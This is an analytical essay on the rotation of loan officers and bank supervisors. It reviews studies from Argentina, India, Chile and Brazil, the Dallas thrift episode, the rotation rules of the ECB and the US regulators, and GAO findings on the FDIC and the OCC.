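The study is smaller than it looks from the headline numbers. Only 284 relationships had lasted 33 months by the end of 2001, and the evidence on what happened as a move approached comes from these. About 165 changed officer in the following quarter, and about 120 did not. The bank's own records ran for three more years, but Hertzberg and colleagues had to stop the main analysis in December 2001 because the central bank closed the registry to the public from January 2002 to March 2003.

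The study also covers an unusual period. No relationship in the sample could reach the three-year mark until late 2000, so all the expected handovers fall in roughly the last year before Argentina defaulted on its public debt in December 2001. For ratings given in 2001, Hertzberg and colleagues checked for defaults into 2002, when the economy collapsed. Their controls account for the general rise in defaults within each industry, but not for the possibility that a crisis makes an officer's private knowledge more useful, for example about which managers could be relied on when money ran short. Two facts count against the crisis as the whole explanation. The computer's rating did not become more predictive, and the officers' ratings lost predictive power again in months 40 to 42, when the crisis was even closer.

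A more basic limit is that the bank rotated all its officers under the same rule, so the study compares officers who expected to move soon with those who expected to move later. Hertzberg and colleagues say they can't tell how officers would have behaved without rotation. In their model, an officer has reasons to put off bad news until late in her assignment, so some of the third-year downgrades may be news that would have come out anyway, at a different time. Officers' ratings were more candid in the third year, but in the second year they added nothing to what other banks already reported. It is therefore unknown whether a bank that never rotated its officers would have had better or worse ratings on average.

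The bank tolerated poor ratings in the second year, and Hertzberg and colleagues infer from this that moving officers more often would have cost it more. But the bank may not have known how poor those ratings were.

Hertzberg and colleagues' article had been cited 158 times by March 2025, according to the economics index EconPapers, but nobody appears to have repeated the test at another bank. The closest parallel comes from auditing. China has required companies to rotate their audit partners since 2004, and *Mandatory audit partner rotation and stock price crash risk* uses that rule to compare companies before and after a change of partner. Researchers often treat a sudden crash in a company's share price as a sign that it had been withholding bad news. The risk of a future crash fell significantly in the outgoing partner's last year, and the new partner's first year had no significant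 effect. As in Argentina, the benefit came before the handover, from someone who knew that a colleague would soon look at the same work.

Other studies of loan officers support parts of the argument. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) found that internal risk ratings became a stronger predictor after Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority in 2002 and 2003. This agrees with the Argentine finding that the quality of a rating depends on the officer's incentives as well as her skill. *Do Relationships Matter?* (Drexler and Schoar, 2014) showed that the harm from losing an officer depends partly on whether she has a reason to pass on what she knows. *Loan officer rotation and credit access* found that rural applicants in Madagascar who had been through a change of officer were more likely to get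 credit, while there was no significant difference for urban applicants. That study did not test for concealed problems.

The Argentine officers also worked with firms that had financial statements, collateral and other lenders. Rotation worsened officers' performance where they relied mainly on soft information, as with the Indian crop loans that Bhowal and colleagues studied.

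## When does rotation make things worse?

The Indian bank that Bhowal and colleagues studied had much the same three-year rule as the Argentine one, but the loans officers made shortly before they left went bad more often than their earlier loans.

### Crop loans with almost nothing on paper

The study covers 43,771 crop loans that 14 rural branches made between October 2005 and May 2012. The manager was the only loan officer at each branch, and 44 officers served during that period. The median loan was 30,000 rupees, or about $450, which the officer could approve alone.

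The farmers had less than two hectares of land each. They filed no tax returns, because India doesn't tax farm income, and they had no audited accounts, no public credit history and no current or savings account at the bank. The whole loan came due at once after 12 months, so the bank couldn't spot trouble from a missed installment. The officer met each borrower in person and had to judge whether he was honest, whether his family would help him through a bad season, and whether he would spend the money on the farm.

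Borrowers failed to repay 63 percent of the loans in full by the due date, and 27 percent of loans stayed unpaid long enough for the bank to class them as non-performing. Politicians tended to intervene when a bank tried to seize a farmer's land or crop, so officers relied instead on their social connections and on the threat of refusing the next loan.

Because every loan ran for a year, an officer could work out which ones her successor would have to collect. Officers who completed a normal term left between their 33rd and 39th month, so a loan made in the first 20 months would fall due while she was still there, but one made after the 27th month almost certainly would not. Bhowal and colleagues compared the loans made before and after each month of an officer's term. They found no significant difference in defaults when they split the loans at any month up to the 26th. From the 27th month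 on, the later loans defaulted more, and the gap widened with every month.

| Loans | Extra defaults, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Made in the last six months of the expected three years | 10 |
| Made in the last three months | 18 |
| Made in the last month | 22 |
| Made in the 7 to 30 days before the officer actually left, compared with her successor's first loans | 35 to 43 |
| Actually passed to a successor | 42 to 48 |

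The first three figures are differences in percentage points, although Bhowal and colleagues write them as percentages. When they compared loans to the same farmer, these became 11, 14 and 32. The estimates adjust for differences between officers, the time of year and the officer's experience in the branch, and the general result holds without adjusting for experience.

The estimate for inherited loans is much larger than the one for the last six months, partly because the six-month comparison counts loans made in months 27 to 30 as ordinary loans. Those loans usually passed to a successor too, so counting them as ordinary narrows the gap. For 36 of the 44 officers, inherited loans defaulted more often than the others.

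### Why neither officer takes the blame

Suppose a loan officer in her 30th month in a post lends to a farmer, then leaves in her 36th. Six months later the loan falls due and the farmer doesn't pay. The officer may have chosen him carelessly, her successor may have failed to keep in touch with him, or the harvest may have been poor. Head office has no document showing which, and either officer could blame the other. The bank's yearly appraisal counted loan performance only when the bank could attribute it to one employee, and promotion depended mostly on length of service anyway.

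When rotation splits a farmer's loan between two officers, both can take less care, because the bank can't tell from repayment alone how well each did their job. This is a case of what Holmström called moral hazard in teams. The problem disappears if one officer handles the loan from start to finish, because the bank can judge her by whether the farmer paid.

Bhowal and colleagues used delayed moves to check what outgoing officers contributed to defaults. An officer who expected to leave after 36 months might stay for 39, so a loan she made in her 26th month, expecting a successor to collect it, fell due while she was still in charge. Such loans defaulted at least 15 percentage points more often than loans she had always expected to collect herself. Since no successor had handled them, the likely explanation is that she took less care over borrowers she expected to hand on. In Argentina,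 too, officers changed their behavior when they expected a successor, whether or not one arrived.

The evidence that successors also slackened is weaker. An officer who lends in her 33rd month and again in her 36th knows that her successor will collect both loans, so she has little reason to treat them differently. Yet the later loans, which spent longer under the successor, defaulted more often. Bhowal and colleagues call this suggestive. But officers might also grow less careful as their last day approaches, which would produce the same pattern.

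Loan officers distrusted the loans they took over. Farmers whose loans had passed to a new officer waited 33 to 40 days longer for their next loan after repaying in full, and some got none within six months. The new officer couldn't tell which borrowers her predecessor had chosen carefully, so her doubts about some borrowers also held up loans to good ones.

### What officers did when a successor could check

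One fact about a returning borrower did stay in the bank's records: whether he had repaid his previous loan. A successor who found that the outgoing officer had been lending to known defaulters could prove it to head office. (Such loans were not unusual, because Indian law requires banks to direct some of their lending to agriculture.)

Officers became more careful about returning borrowers' earlier defaults as they neared the end of their time in a branch. Among these borrowers, the rate of earlier default was 11.4 percent lower for loans that passed to a successor than for loans that didn't. The effect is modest, but it runs counter to the rise in defaults. The number and value of loans, which head office could also check, did not change significantly before an officer moved.

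The late loans therefore looked slightly better than the earlier ones on the main thing a successor could look up, but they failed more often. In India, the threat of a successor made officers more careful, but only about what the records covered. An officer who knows which facts her successor can check has a reason to take care over those and neglect the others.

The extra defaults could mean that rotation exposed old problems, but the evidence suggests otherwise. Loan officers sometimes "evergreen" a bad loan by lending the borrower more money to pay it off, so that no default appears. If outgoing officers had been doing this and their successors refused to continue, defaults would rise after a handover. The loans that stayed with the original officer count against this explanation, though not decisively, because an officer who knew that somebody would soon inspect her books might have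 stopped evergreening herself. Bhowal and colleagues' other check is more convincing. They looked only at farmers who had borrowed once from the outgoing officer, so she had no earlier loan of her own to disguise. The loans that passed to a successor still defaulted more often.

### The Indian and Argentine banks together

Bhowal and colleagues attribute the difference between the two banks to hard information, which was available for the Argentine companies but mostly not for the Indian farmers.

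However, the Argentine study tested how well officers rated their existing borrowers, while the Indian study tested whether borrowers repaid new loans. Rotation could have both effects at the same bank, making officers more candid about old loans and more careless about new ones. The banks also differed in ownership, borrower size and how much an officer's career depended on her loans. With only two banks, any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

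The better evidence about verifiable information comes from inside the Indian bank, where the same officers, facing the same move, became more careful about borrowers' repayment records and apparently less careful about their character and prospects. Differences between countries or employers can't explain this difference in care.

Hard information doesn't solve the problem completely either. Bhowal and colleagues point out that an officer could evergreen installment loans until she leaves, so that every payment appears to have arrived on time. A successor who checked only the payment history would find nothing wrong.

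### What the bank loses when an officer leaves

Even a careful loan officer takes some knowledge of her borrowers with her when she is rotated. In Chile, Drexler and Schoar found that small businesses whose loan officer was away were less likely to get new loans from the bank, more likely to apply elsewhere and more likely to miss payments.

*Does Soft Information Matters?* (Drexler and Schoar, 2011), an early draft of the study, gives separate figures for each kind of absence, though these may differ from the published ones. Sick leave provides the clearest evidence because neither the bank nor the officer could plan for it. While an officer was ill, her clients were 0.9 percentage points less likely to take a new loan in a given month, a fall of about a fifth, and 1.7 points more likely to miss a payment, a rise of about a sixth. When an officer took maternity leave, which the bank had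 months to prepare for, missed payments did not rise, but clients took fewer new loans, perhaps because they were waiting for her to come back.

Clients of dismissed officers did worst. They received far fewer new loans, paid higher interest rates and missed many more payments. Drexler and Schoar suggest that their replacements had a reason to cut the bank's losses and report bad borrowers, as successors would after a rotation. But the bank may have dismissed the original officers because their loans were already failing.

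The Chilean officers were absent or had left, so this evidence does not come from planned rotation. Maternity leave is the closest case to a scheduled move, since everyone knows the date and the officer can introduce her clients to her replacement. The comparison is imperfect because an officer on maternity leave usually comes back and has a reason to keep her clients content.

Advance notice also had a drawback in India. Among loans passed to a successor, those from officers who served their full term defaulted at least 17 percentage points more often than those from officers the bank moved early. Bhowal and colleagues treat this result cautiously because they didn't know why the bank moved some officers early. But it fits their explanation, since an officer who knows when she will leave has time both to hand over properly and to slacken.

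Evidence on general staff turnover covers many more banks but is less informative about rotation. *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* (Norden, Van Doornik and Wang, 2025) used monthly employment records from Brazil for 2003 to 2019 and found that banks with higher turnover had smaller buffers against loan losses, faster loan growth and lower profits. A 2022 draft, *Labor Turnover and Bank Risk* (Norden, Van Doornik and Wang, 2022), also found that high-turnover banks lent more to borrowers with poor credit ratings. This points to greater risk, whereas smaller buffers alone could mean that the banks had safer loans.

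Struggling banks might lose more staff, in which case risk would cause turnover rather than the reverse. Norden and colleagues partly addressed this by using turnover at other local employers to predict turnover at each bank. They also checked bank employees whose jobs had nothing to do with financial services, to test whether some other local disruption explained the results.

The 2022 draft counted transfers within a bank as well as new hires, and transfers are the closest thing to rotation in the data. They did less harm than other kinds of turnover, which makes sense if a transferred employee can still answer a successor's questions. The harm was greater for loan officers than for other staff, and greater when people moved between municipalities, so a rotation scheme that sends loan officers to distant branches combines both risks. The transfers weren't necessarily scheduled, though,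 so the result doesn't measure how much harm a rotation rule would do.

Rotation keeps staff within the bank, so losing them to other employers is a separate danger. Ongena, Heo and Midili (2025), in *Skilled Labor Mobility and Bank Default*, used job advertisements to measure how easily skilled bank staff could move. They found that greater mobility made banks more likely to default. The effect came entirely from demand for risk officers and occurred mainly at banks that were losing more staff than they gained.

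### When the Dallas office lost its supervisors

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home mortgages. The bank covering Texas, Louisiana, Arkansas, Mississippi and New Mexico moved its office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas in September 1983, only a few months after the banks' national board approved the change. Of its 48 supervision staff, 37 resigned, including the head of the division, and most of the 11 who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts.

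In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) used the supervisory office's move to measure the effect of supervision. The office moved for better transport links, not because of the thrifts' condition, so later changes in the thrifts' behavior probably resulted from losing their supervisors. The published abstract reports riskier lending, faster growth, weaker capital and more failures. The detailed figures come from an earlier draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018).

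The examiners who checked the thrifts' accounts belonged to a separate organization and did not leave in such numbers. But examinations per thrift fell by 28 percent, many were cut to less than a day, and the share of trainees among the examiners was about twice the national figure. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) notes that training newcomers to the level of the senior people who had left would take years.

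By the end of 1985, the affected thrifts' risky property investments, as a share of assets, had risen by about 7 percentage points more than those of thrifts elsewhere. The affected thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster. Their reported capital ratios improved by 0.2 to 0.4 points, but this came from accounting devices such as booking unearned discounts as capital. Without such items, their capital fell by about 1 percent of assets relative to other thrifts, and few people were left to notice the growing risk.

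Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervisors caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. They call the calculation naive. It applies failure rates from other districts to the extra risk and multiplies by the average cost of a failure, so it gives only a rough estimate of the damage. The evidence that risk rose is stronger. Similar commercial banks in the same district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change, and the results did not depend on Texas or on the region's oil industry.

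This was a loss of staff, not a planned rotation. It shows what can happen when a supervisor replaces experienced people with trainees, or doesn't replace them at all, but it can't separate the effect of having fewer people from that of having less experienced ones.

The rescue is better evidence about rotation than the collapse. Early in 1986, other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners to the Dallas office for six weeks. They had no soft information about the local thrifts, many of which had not had a comprehensive examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76 percent that year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The thrifts' extra risk-taking stopped growing when the visiting staff arrived.

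These visitors' success suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the main weakness of a new examiner. But there were many of them, and they were backed by an agency that had decided to act, so their success doesn't show that replacing one examiner with another would uncover as much. Falling oil prices may also have made risky property lending less attractive by the mid-1980s. Kandrac and Schlusche think the visitors might have achieved even more had they known the thrifts better.

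### How often to rotate

Each rotation gives a bank a new officer who is still learning about her borrowers and, later, an officer who is about to leave. In India, defaults were higher on loans an officer made early in her time at a branch, fell as she gained experience, and rose again as her move approached. Shorter assignments would have left less time in between, when defaults were lower.

The length of the loans matters too. If officers lend at a steady rate, the share of loans that a successor inherits is roughly the length of the loan divided by the length of the assignment. (This calculation is not from Bhowal and colleagues.) The average assignment in their data was 30 months, including officers who left early, so successors should have inherited 12/30, or 40 percent, of the one-year loans. They inherited 17,264 of the 43,771, or 39 percent. The share would be 20 percent with five-year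 assignments and 67 percent with 18-month assignments.

Longer assignments have the opposite drawback. Officers' ratings in Argentina became informative again only as a move came near, so a five-year rule might have lengthened the period when they were uninformative. The Argentine and Indian banks both used a three-year rule, so neither study can show whether two years or five would have been better.

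A bank that relies on its officers' personal judgment has a reason to rotate them less often than a bank whose borrowers leave plenty of evidence, and to check their work in some other way. It could also stop officers from making loans they won't be there to collect in their final months in a post, or require them to write down their reasons when they approve each loan. These studies didn't test either measure.

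Keeping the date of a move secret would make it harder for an officer to plan to ease off beforehand, but it would also prevent a proper handover, and the Chilean results suggest that unexpected absences are costly. A bank could instead announce the period in which a move will come, but not the exact day.

An examiner has no loans to pass on, so the interval between rotations depends more on how long it takes to understand a bank and whether a capable replacement is available. The Indian bank delayed an officer's move until her replacement was ready. When the Dallas office moved, it had replacements for almost none of its field supervisors.

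## What rotation rules do the ECB and the US bank regulators follow?

The ECB and the three federal agencies that supervise US banks all hold that one person should lead the supervision of a large bank for no more than about five years. The rules are mainly meant to keep supervisors from getting too close to banks, not to create the threat of exposure that worked on loan officers in Argentina. The agencies differ on who must rotate, and most let some influential people stay in place.

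### The ECB's coordinators and their teams

The ECB appoints the coordinator of a Joint Supervisory Team for three to five years, depending on the bank's risk profile and complexity. Danièle Nouy, then chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, told a member of the European Parliament in *State of play regarding the nationality of Joint Supervisory Team coordinators* (Nouy, 2017) that coordinators must change banks to prevent "overly close relationships" with the banks they supervise. A separate rule, that a coordinator generally does not come from the bank's home country, deals with ties the coordinator might already have. Nouy's reason for that rule was neutrality.

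Neither rule was fully in force at first. When the ECB began supervising large banks in 2014, some coordinators in one of its departments had the same nationality as the bank they supervised. The ECB started phasing out these cases in June 2016, and Nouy wrote in a June 2017 letter that she expected none to remain by that August. The ECB still says coordinators "generally" come from another country, which leaves room for exceptions.

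The ECB announced the principle of rotation in March 2015 but was still working out how to apply it more than two years later. Nouy planned for the first group to move in January 2018 and more to follow each year, so that all the ECB's team members would have moved within five years. A coordinator who started in late 2014 would have served about three years when the first moves began.

Nouy added that rotation should preserve what the ECB knows about each bank. The ECB's *Supervisory Manual* (2024) accordingly notes that a team's members can't all rotate at once. Colleagues who stay can tell a new coordinator where to look, but they can also pass on the team's settled opinion of the bank.

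Her five-year plan covered only the ECB's own staff. National supervisors' staff on each team have local coordinators, who help run the supervision and represent their authorities' views. A bank's home supervisor therefore keeps a voice in the team, whatever the overall coordinator's nationality. The manual sets a term for the overall coordinator, but other members are only expected to rotate regularly.

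The manual is not legally binding either. The ECB can depart from it in a particular case if it has good reasons and treats banks equally, so a coordinator could in principle stay for a sixth year. A separate ECB department leads on-site inspections, which also gives the ECB a second view of a bank without rotating staff, though members of the bank's supervisory team may take part.

### The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC

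The OCC's examiners in charge of large banks must move to a different bank every five years, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). Team leads, who run the work on one type of risk, must change positions every ten years. But they can do this without leaving the bank, for example by leading the credit risk team for ten years and then the asset management team for another ten.

Deputy comptrollers rank above the examiners in charge. Each oversees several large banks and reviews formal enforcement actions. The OCC did not require them to rotate, although those in office at the time had served only about three and a half years on average. In 2018 the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, or 36 per bank. A new examiner in charge therefore takes over a large team, most of whom already know the bank.

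GAO found that the OCC assessed its risk of regulatory capture using only two measures, the tone of its press coverage and how much its examiners rotated. The rotation measure was weak because a team lead who took on a new subject at the same bank counted as having rotated. The OCC later added ethics problems involving former employees to its assessment, as GAO noted when it closed its recommendation on the issue.

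GAO reported in 2024 that the Federal Reserve and the OCC both require staff in roles similar to that of the FDIC's large-bank case managers to rotate every five years, but it gave no further details of the Federal Reserve's rule.

The FDIC has the most detailed rules for examiners in charge. In 2020 GAO reported that an examiner in charge of a large bank serves for five years and must then stay off that bank for at least 24 months. Since 2019, the FDIC has limited an examiner in charge of a small bank to leading two examinations of it in a row. Before that, it relied largely on informal practice. The FDIC examines small banks every 12 to 18 months, so the limit is three years or less.

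| Authority | Who must move | Who can stay |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | Coordinators, after three to five years; other ECB team members, within five years under the 2017 plan | National supervisors' staff, whom the 2017 plan did not cover |
| OCC | Examiners in charge of large banks, after five years; team leads, after ten | Deputy comptrollers; team leads who change subject at the same bank |
| Federal Reserve | Staff in similar lead roles, after five years | GAO gives no details |
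| FDIC | Examiners in charge of large banks, after five years; examiners in charge of small banks, after two examinations in a row | Case managers |

### Have the rules changed since 2024?

US regulators have been revising how they supervise banks and may have changed the rotation rules too. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced on 18 December that it was publishing the first of several internal manuals for supervising the largest banks. The manuals describe its working methods in detail, but it is unclear from them whether the five-year limit still applies.

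The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025), which covers the largest US banking groups, dates from April 2025, and its *Large Financial Institution (LFI) Supervision Operating Manual* (2022) is three years older. In early 2026 the Federal Reserve was still updating the manuals to match its new statement of supervisory operating principles, so the published versions describe how it worked before the change. The April 2025 manual lists the duties of the person who leads the team for each bank, but that job description doesn't say how long the person can serve. A limit could easily be in other guidance, so the omission is not evidence that the Federal Reserve has dropped its rotation rule.

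The most detailed account of the OCC's five-year limit is in GAO's 2019 and 2024 reports, which also predate the latest changes. The US limits are therefore best treated as the rules in force in November 2024.

According to the manuals, the Federal Reserve doesn't rely on rotation alone for a fresh view. Besides the dedicated team for each bank, it has teams that examine one subject, such as liquidity, at several banks. Sometimes the same examiners visit every bank in the group, so they can see that one bank's habits are unusual even if its dedicated team has come to accept them. The dedicated team still has a good deal of influence, because both teams are supposed to agree on the documents before final approval and the dedicated team signs the letter to the bank.

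### The FDIC's case managers

At the FDIC, a case manager reviews the draft examination report and can revise the proposed ratings after discussing them with the examiner in charge and getting approval from the regional office. The case manager also follows up on whether the bank fixes its problems. In 2024 the FDIC did not require case managers to rotate, even at its largest banks.

This could undo much of the benefit of rotating examiners. A new examiner in charge might notice something that the previous one had come to accept, only for a case manager who has dealt with the bank for ten years to remove it from the report. GAO interviewed 109 examiners at the three agencies. They were not a representative sample, but their accounts suggest that the danger is real. Besides the deleted findings described earlier, FDIC examiners told GAO that a manager had added a violation to a report with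 no explanation or supporting evidence in the file. Examiners for two banks described biased behavior by case managers, including informal meetings with banks that may have been inappropriate.

OCC examiners knew of no case where their office had told them to change their recommendations. The OCC and the Federal Reserve hold "vetting" meetings, where managers, examiners and specialists discuss findings before making decisions. The FDIC did not require such meetings for its large banks.

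GAO recommended that the FDIC consider rotating its case managers, and the FDIC disagreed. It argued that case managers guarded against capture by checking the work of examiners who might have grown too close to a bank. It also complained that GAO had overlooked its other safeguards. The OCC and the Federal Reserve had no equivalent job, so the FDIC couldn't tell which positions GAO was comparing. It added that case managers worked in regional offices and visited banks only for occasional meetings.

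The first of these objections has some force, because GAO had treated case managers as a safeguard in its 2020 report. In 2024 GAO replied that its new evidence pointed to a risk of capture among managers too. This is reasonable, because someone who can overrule an examiner can also protect a bank from one. The FDIC also accepts the general argument for rotation, since it lists rotating examiners in charge among its own defenses against capture.

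GAO made some concessions. It accepted that rotating every case manager could be onerous, and it limited the recommendation to the banks that the FDIC examines continuously. There were 55 of these in March 2024, compared with 2,853 examined periodically. In the final wording, GAO asked the FDIC only to "consider" a requirement.

The evidence for the recommendation remains thin. The FDIC objected that some findings seemed to come solely from interviews with individual examiners. GAO had promised the examiners anonymity, partly because some feared retaliation, so it didn't tell FDIC management exactly what they had said. Promising anonymity probably made the examiners more candid, but it also made their accounts harder to dispute.

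Rotation would also not address the examiners' main complaint, that managers changed their findings without asking them, because a new case manager could do the same. Vetting meetings would address this more directly, and the FDIC generally agreed with GAO's separate recommendation to introduce a formal vetting process for its large banks. Rotation is better suited to the other complaint, about cosy relationships between case managers and banks.

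GAO repeated its call for the FDIC to rotate case managers in a 2026 letter to the agency's chair, Travis Hill, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. It argued that rotation would help keep decisions about problem banks independent and based on evidence.

### What a departing examiner leaves on file

A new examiner can check a predecessor's judgment against the bank's current condition, but needs the old files to see why the predecessor reached it. In a 2019 report on the OCC, GAO examined the files of three large-bank examinations, interviewed 69 staff, and found serious gaps in the files. The OCC required its teams to keep their final conclusions, supporting papers, and formal letters to the bank, but did not require them to record their internal discussions about whether to act or their conversations with the bank.

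The OCC also told teams to delete drafts. In one examination, the file names showed that the final letter to the bank was the ninth version and the final internal memorandum was the third. The earlier versions were gone, so nobody could see what reviewers had changed. OCC officials said deleting drafts made it easier to find the documents that mattered, although they had not identified any cost or storage problems from keeping them.

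In two of the three examinations, staff had proposed a "matter requiring attention", the OCC's formal written notice that a bank must fix a problem, but the final letter left it out. One file recorded that the bank had started work on the problem and that another regulator planned to look at it, but not why the team had dropped the matter. Dropping it may have been sensible, but a successor couldn't have told whether the team had weighed the evidence or given in to the bank.

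Conversations with banks were documented even less. Of the 69 staff GAO interviewed, 67 regularly met or spoke with bank officials during examinations. Thirty-three mentioned an unofficial meeting to go over their findings with the bank before the formal closing meeting, and six said that information from this meeting could change what they eventually reported. But none of the three files contained minutes of any meeting.

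The OCC now requires examiners to explain in writing why a proposed matter requiring attention did not reach the final letter. It has also set more detailed standards for what each team member must document, and its internal reviewers check whether teams comply. GAO treated these changes as sufficient and closed all three of its recommendations on record-keeping. However, the second recommendation was to keep the drafts, and GAO's note on closing it describes better explanations but does not mention whether the OCC has stopped deleting drafts. An OCC examiner who takes over a bank can now learn the official reason a finding was dropped but may still be unable to see how the text changed.

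In 2020 GAO reported that for banks with satisfactory ratings, the FDIC generally deleted all examination papers except the final report after one examination cycle. FDIC officials said the older papers were obsolete once a new examination was complete and that deleting them protected sensitive information. The FDIC made exceptions for continuing concerns and possible evidence of insider abuse.

The deletion rule and the small-bank rotation rule work against each other, though this is an inference from the rules and not a GAO finding. Suppose an examiner leads two examinations of a small bank and then hands it to a successor. Because the second examination is complete, the FDIC can delete the papers from the first. The successor can read both final reports but can check only the second against its supporting papers. If the first examiner had gradually become more lenient, much of the evidence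 would be gone. The deletion rule also affects only banks with satisfactory ratings, where an overly friendly examiner's work would be hardest to spot.

Missing information also weakens another FDIC safeguard. When an examiner in charge takes a job at a bank he examined in the previous 18 months, the FDIC is supposed to review his workpapers for signs of bias. GAO found that the FDIC had no process for finding out where departing examiners were going to work, so it could miss cases that needed review.

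Even the records the FDIC kept could mislead a new examiner. GAO compared the plans for eight small-bank examinations with the final reports, and two of the reports omitted some of the high-risk areas that examiners had planned to review. One left out three of six areas, all concerning the bank's exposure to market risk. In that examination, the examiners raised the bank's market-risk rating to the highest grade, and according to the file, they had followed the plan. FDIC officials explained that reports generally cover only adverse findings, so the examiners may have checked those areas and found nothing wrong, but a successor could not tell that from the report.

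GAO also looked at five serious concerns that case managers had marked as completed. It could not tell from the FDIC's tracking system how the bank had solved the problem in any of the five cases, and in two the system recorded only the bank's plans. A new examiner who trusted that label would have no reason to check the problem again. The GAO reports describe the FDIC's practices in 2020, which may have changed since.

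The Federal Reserve's manuals require a fuller record. Examiners who disagree with a conclusion must put their views in the examination memoranda, and a separate document tracks how each finding changes between the examiner's version and the final decision. Teams must keep significant drafts of letters to banks and record the reasons for changes. A successor could therefore learn that a colleague had raised a concern and been overruled, which is probably one of the most useful things for her to know. The manuals don't show how well examiners follow these instructions.

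### Silicon Valley Bank: known problems that nobody escalated

The Federal Reserve already knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems, so better files would have made little difference there. In July 2022, officials began an informal enforcement action asking the bank to commit to specific improvements, but they had not finished it when the bank failed in March 2023.

In 2024, GAO concluded that the Federal Reserve's lack of enforceable standards for governance and risk management may have contributed to the delay. The Federal Reserve had only written guidance, and under its own regulations since 2021, it doesn't take enforcement action merely because a bank departs from guidance. The OCC has had enforceable standards for large banks since 2014. Federal Reserve officials disagreed that they needed new rules, since the law already let them act against any unsafe practice.

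Rotation helps uncover concealed problems. When problems are already on record, it may even add to the delay in enforcement if the new supervisor wants to confirm them herself before backing an action.

Rotation could still help where examiners or managers have grown close to a bank. They may acknowledge its problems but keep giving it more time, and a newcomer might be less patient. GAO included rotation in a report on escalation for this reason. But Silicon Valley Bank is a poor example, because the Federal Reserve supervised it, and the Fed was one of the two agencies that GAO cited to the FDIC as already having a five-year limit. The FDIC did supervise Signature Bank, but there too examiners had identified liquidity problems in the five years before the failure.

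Deadlines address slow escalation more directly than rotation does, because they apply no matter who is in charge. The OCC aims to present a proposed enforcement action to a bank within 180 days of starting the examination work that uncovered the problem. The Federal Reserve had no such deadline for complex cases. GAO found that the Fed downgraded one large bank in June 2022 but did not take informal action against it until April 2023. Since August 2023, the FDIC has told its examiners to consider escalating any problem that a bank has not corrected by the next examination cycle. Examiners who decide not to escalate must justify this in writing to the regional office.

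## Does changing the supervisor change what is found?

The rotation rules are based on the assumption that a new supervisor will notice something the old one missed or excused. For about thirty years, federal examiners and examiners from state banking departments in the United States have taken turns leading examinations of most smaller state-chartered banks. Congress adopted this arrangement to cut paperwork, but it comes close to testing the assumption. Several groups of economists with access to the confidential ratings have compared what federal and state examiners find at the same bank.

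### Federal and state examiners taking turns

The Riegle Act of 1994 allowed federal agencies to accept a state's examination in place of their own. State and federal examiners now generally alternate every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. The federal examiner comes from the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise from the FDIC. In the years the first of these studies covers, only banks with an overall rating of 1 or 2 took part, so every bank on the schedule had looked healthy at its last examination.

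The rotation schedule is useful to researchers because it assigns examiners by date, whatever the bank's condition. Normally a bank in trouble attracts more and tougher examiners, which makes it hard to tell whether they were better at finding problems or the bank had more problems to find.

*Inconsistent Regulators*, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, compares federal and state examiners' ratings of banks from 1996 to 2010. It was published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014, but the detailed figures here come from the April 2013 draft. If federal and state examiners judged banks alike, each group would account for about half of the downgrades and half of the upgrades.

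| Banks | Share of downgrades by federal examiners | Share of upgrades by federal examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve System | 73 percent | 35 percent |
| Other state-chartered banks | 60 percent | 46 percent |
| All banks on the schedule | 62 percent | 45 percent |

Federal examiners also made 69 percent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, which bring much closer supervision. The published abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators* says federal examiners downgrade banks "almost twice as frequently" as state examiners, though 62 to 38 is closer to 1.6 times. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

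A bank's rating therefore tends to zigzag. The average rating worsened by 0.07 points after a federal examination and improved by 0.05 after the following state examination. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues take this as a sign that state examiners were undoing the federal examiners' work. But some of the improvement may be real, because a bank with a bad rating usually tries to fix whatever caused it. Federal examiners give more of the bad ratings, so state examiners more often arrive after the repairs.

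### Which examiner was right?

In the quarters after a federal examination, banks reported more overdue loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios than in the quarters after a state examination. The shifts were small, at 3 to 5 percent of a bank's usual variation for each extra quarter under a federal examiner. But a federal examination doesn't cause borrowers to fall behind, so some of these loans were probably already bad before it.

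Banks began to adjust their reported profits, costs and bad loans in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues call window-dressing. The loan officers in Argentina did something similar before a handover, when they expected someone else to check their work.

The state examiners gave better ratings even though they also knew that a federal examiner would look at the same bank within 18 months and might contradict them. They might have been even more lenient with no federal successor, but nobody has observed that case. Even so, the threat of exposure seems to affect examiners less than it affects loan officers, perhaps because a state examiner loses little when a federal colleague disagrees with her.

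Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues also looked for signs that leniency did harm. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of their bailout money from the 2008 crisis, and where the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets at steeper discounts. Banks that federal examiners had rated unusually harshly compared with state examiners were also more likely to become "problem banks" later, and an increase of one standard deviation in that gap raised the likelihood by 40 percent.

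The last result is weaker than it sounds, because a problem bank is by definition one that examiners have rated 4 or 5. Some of the later bad ratings may have come from the same federal agency that had been harsh before. Bank failures and unrepaid bailouts depend less on examiners' opinions, but that comparison is between whole states, which differ in many other ways. The economists say these patterns don't prove that leniency caused the losses.

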